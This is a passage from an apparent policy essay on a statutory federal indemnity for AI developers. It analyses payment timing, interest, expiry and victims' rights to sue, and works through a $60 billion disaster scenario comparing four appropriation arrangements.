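> The United States shall pay each covered liability within 60 days after it becomes final, whether or not the developer has paid it first. The developer, or a person with a final judgment against the developer, may sue for that payment in the Court of Federal Claims and recover interest.

Some indemnities only reimburse a company for money it has already paid. Such an indemnity would be useless to a developer that owed $40 billion and had $10 billion, because it could not make the payment required for reimbursement. The words "whether or not the developer has paid it first" make the government responsible as soon as the liability is final.

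Letting victims sue keeps the indemnity available to them if the developer goes bankrupt. If only the developer could collect, its lenders and suppliers might claim a share of the money, or its managers might have little interest in pursuing a claim that wouldn't benefit shareholders.

The law also has to provide for interest. Under section 2516 of title 28, the Court of Federal Claims can award interest on a claim against the United States only if a contract or an act of Congress expressly provides for it. KBR waited more than twelve years for a ruling on its indemnity from the Army. At 4 percent simple interest, $40 billion would accrue $19.2 billion over twelve years. Without having to pay that interest, the government would have a strong financial reason to keep litigating.

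When claims exceed the available money, paying each judgment as it becomes final would favor victims whose cases finished early. Someone whose illness took ten years to appear might receive nothing. Congress could copy the nuclear law's requirement that a court approve a plan for distributing the money. The 60-day deadline would then apply to payments under that plan.

### What happens when the law expires

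Trout recommends an expiry date so that Congress has to reconsider the program as AI changes. Congress has set expiry dates for both nuclear indemnities and terrorism insurance. Terrorism insurance is easier to end because the date of an attack shows whether the program was still in force. Harm from an AI model may begin years after the model's release, and the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

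> The Secretary may not make a new agreement after December 31, 2036. An agreement made by that date continues to cover every model released while it was in force, for claims that victims file within 20 years of the model's release.

The first sentence ends only the power to sign new agreements. Without the second sentence, the government could argue that an agreement covered only disasters that happened before 2037, even if the developer had paid fees for a model that people were still using. The 20-year period gives the government's coverage an end date, unlike a promise to cover a model forever.

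If a later Congress ended the program before a disaster, a developer with a signed agreement could still sue for breach of contract, while one relying only on the statute would probably have no claim.

### A $60 billion disaster

Suppose a listed model causes $60 billion in valid claims. The developer has $2 billion of private insurance, and the federal government has promised to cover the next $40 billion. This leaves $18 billion uncovered. The developer can pay $10 billion from its own assets before it goes bankrupt.

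The table compares what the victims would receive under four arrangements, ignoring legal costs. The amounts include the $12 billion that the insurer and the developer can pay without federal help.

| Arrangement | Does the government owe $40 billion? | Must Congress vote again? | What victims can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency contract with no special statute | No | Yes | $12 billion |
| Authority to sign but no appropriation | Yes | Yes, unless a lawsuit succeeds | $12 billion at first, $52 billion eventually |
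| Payment subject to later appropriations | Not until Congress provides the money | Yes | $12 billion |
| Authority to sign and a standing appropriation | Yes | No | $52 billion |

In the first case, the contract is void and the developer has to ask Congress for relief. A more careful agency could have promised a small indemnity from its own budget, but a valid one of $500 million would cover less than 1 percent of the claims.

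If the law authorizes an agency to sign an indemnity agreement but appropriates no money for it, the developer would have a good claim against the government. To collect, though, it would have to persuade Congress to provide the money or win a lawsuit, after already losing lawsuits to the victims. The developer might go bankrupt before it won, which is why the victims' own right to sue matters.

If payment is subject to later appropriations, as in the space launch law, the developer has no claim to enforce. Congress might appropriate the full $40 billion within a month, or $5 billion, or nothing. Until Congress votes, the victims are in the same position as if the agency had signed a void contract, except that a statute might require the President to send Congress a compensation plan.

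Of the four options, only the standing appropriation would pay victims without a new vote or a second lawsuit, provided that the Secretary certifies the incident and does not dispute the claims. Even then, payments would fall $8 billion short, and victims would receive about 87 cents on the dollar.

Congress could also limit the developer's liability to the $42 billion that the insurer and the government cover, as it does for nuclear contractors. The developer would keep its $10 billion and survive, while the victims would receive $42 billion, or 70 cents on the dollar. If the statute indemnified the developer without limiting its liability, the victims would receive $10 billion more, but the developer would not survive.

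### Should Congress keep a vote on each payment?

There is a serious case for making Congress vote on payment after a disaster. Nobody knows how large or how likely an AI catastrophe is, so Congress would be guessing if it promised money in advance. CSIS, which supports a federal backstop, warns that creating one before loss data exists would mean authorizing it "in the dark." After a disaster, legislators would know whether the developer had been reckless, how badly the victims needed money and what else the country had to pay for. They might give $40 billion directly to hospitals and injured people instead of paying judgments in the order and amounts set by courts.

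A vote would also let voters hold their representatives responsible for the largest payments. The reaction to Friar's remarks suggests that many voters would object to an automatic payment for an AI company's liabilities. Developers might take more care if they could not be certain that the government would pay.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Trout points out that governments can't credibly promise to withhold help after a major disaster, so a developer may expect a rescue whether or not a law guarantees one. If the government commits itself in advance, it can at least charge for the protection and attach safety conditions. It would struggle to charge a realistic price for a promise that Congress could ignore.

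The main reply is that neither the developer nor the victims have an assured claim if Congress keeps its vote. A bank could not treat the promise as protection when lending to the developer. A hospital choosing an AI model could not assume that its patients would have anyone to collect from. People injured in a disaster would have to compete for legislators' attention, and those backed by a well-organized group would probably do better.

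Congress could split the $40 billion federal layer by providing a standing appropriation for the first $10 billion, reserved for death and injury claims, and requiring another vote before paying any of the remaining $30 billion. In the $60 billion disaster, victims could then count on $22 billion without another vote, if their death and injury claims came to at least $10 billion. The agreement would have to state plainly that the government did not yet owe the other $30 billion. Otherwise the developer could argue that the government had made a binding promise of the full $40 billion and sue for the rest.
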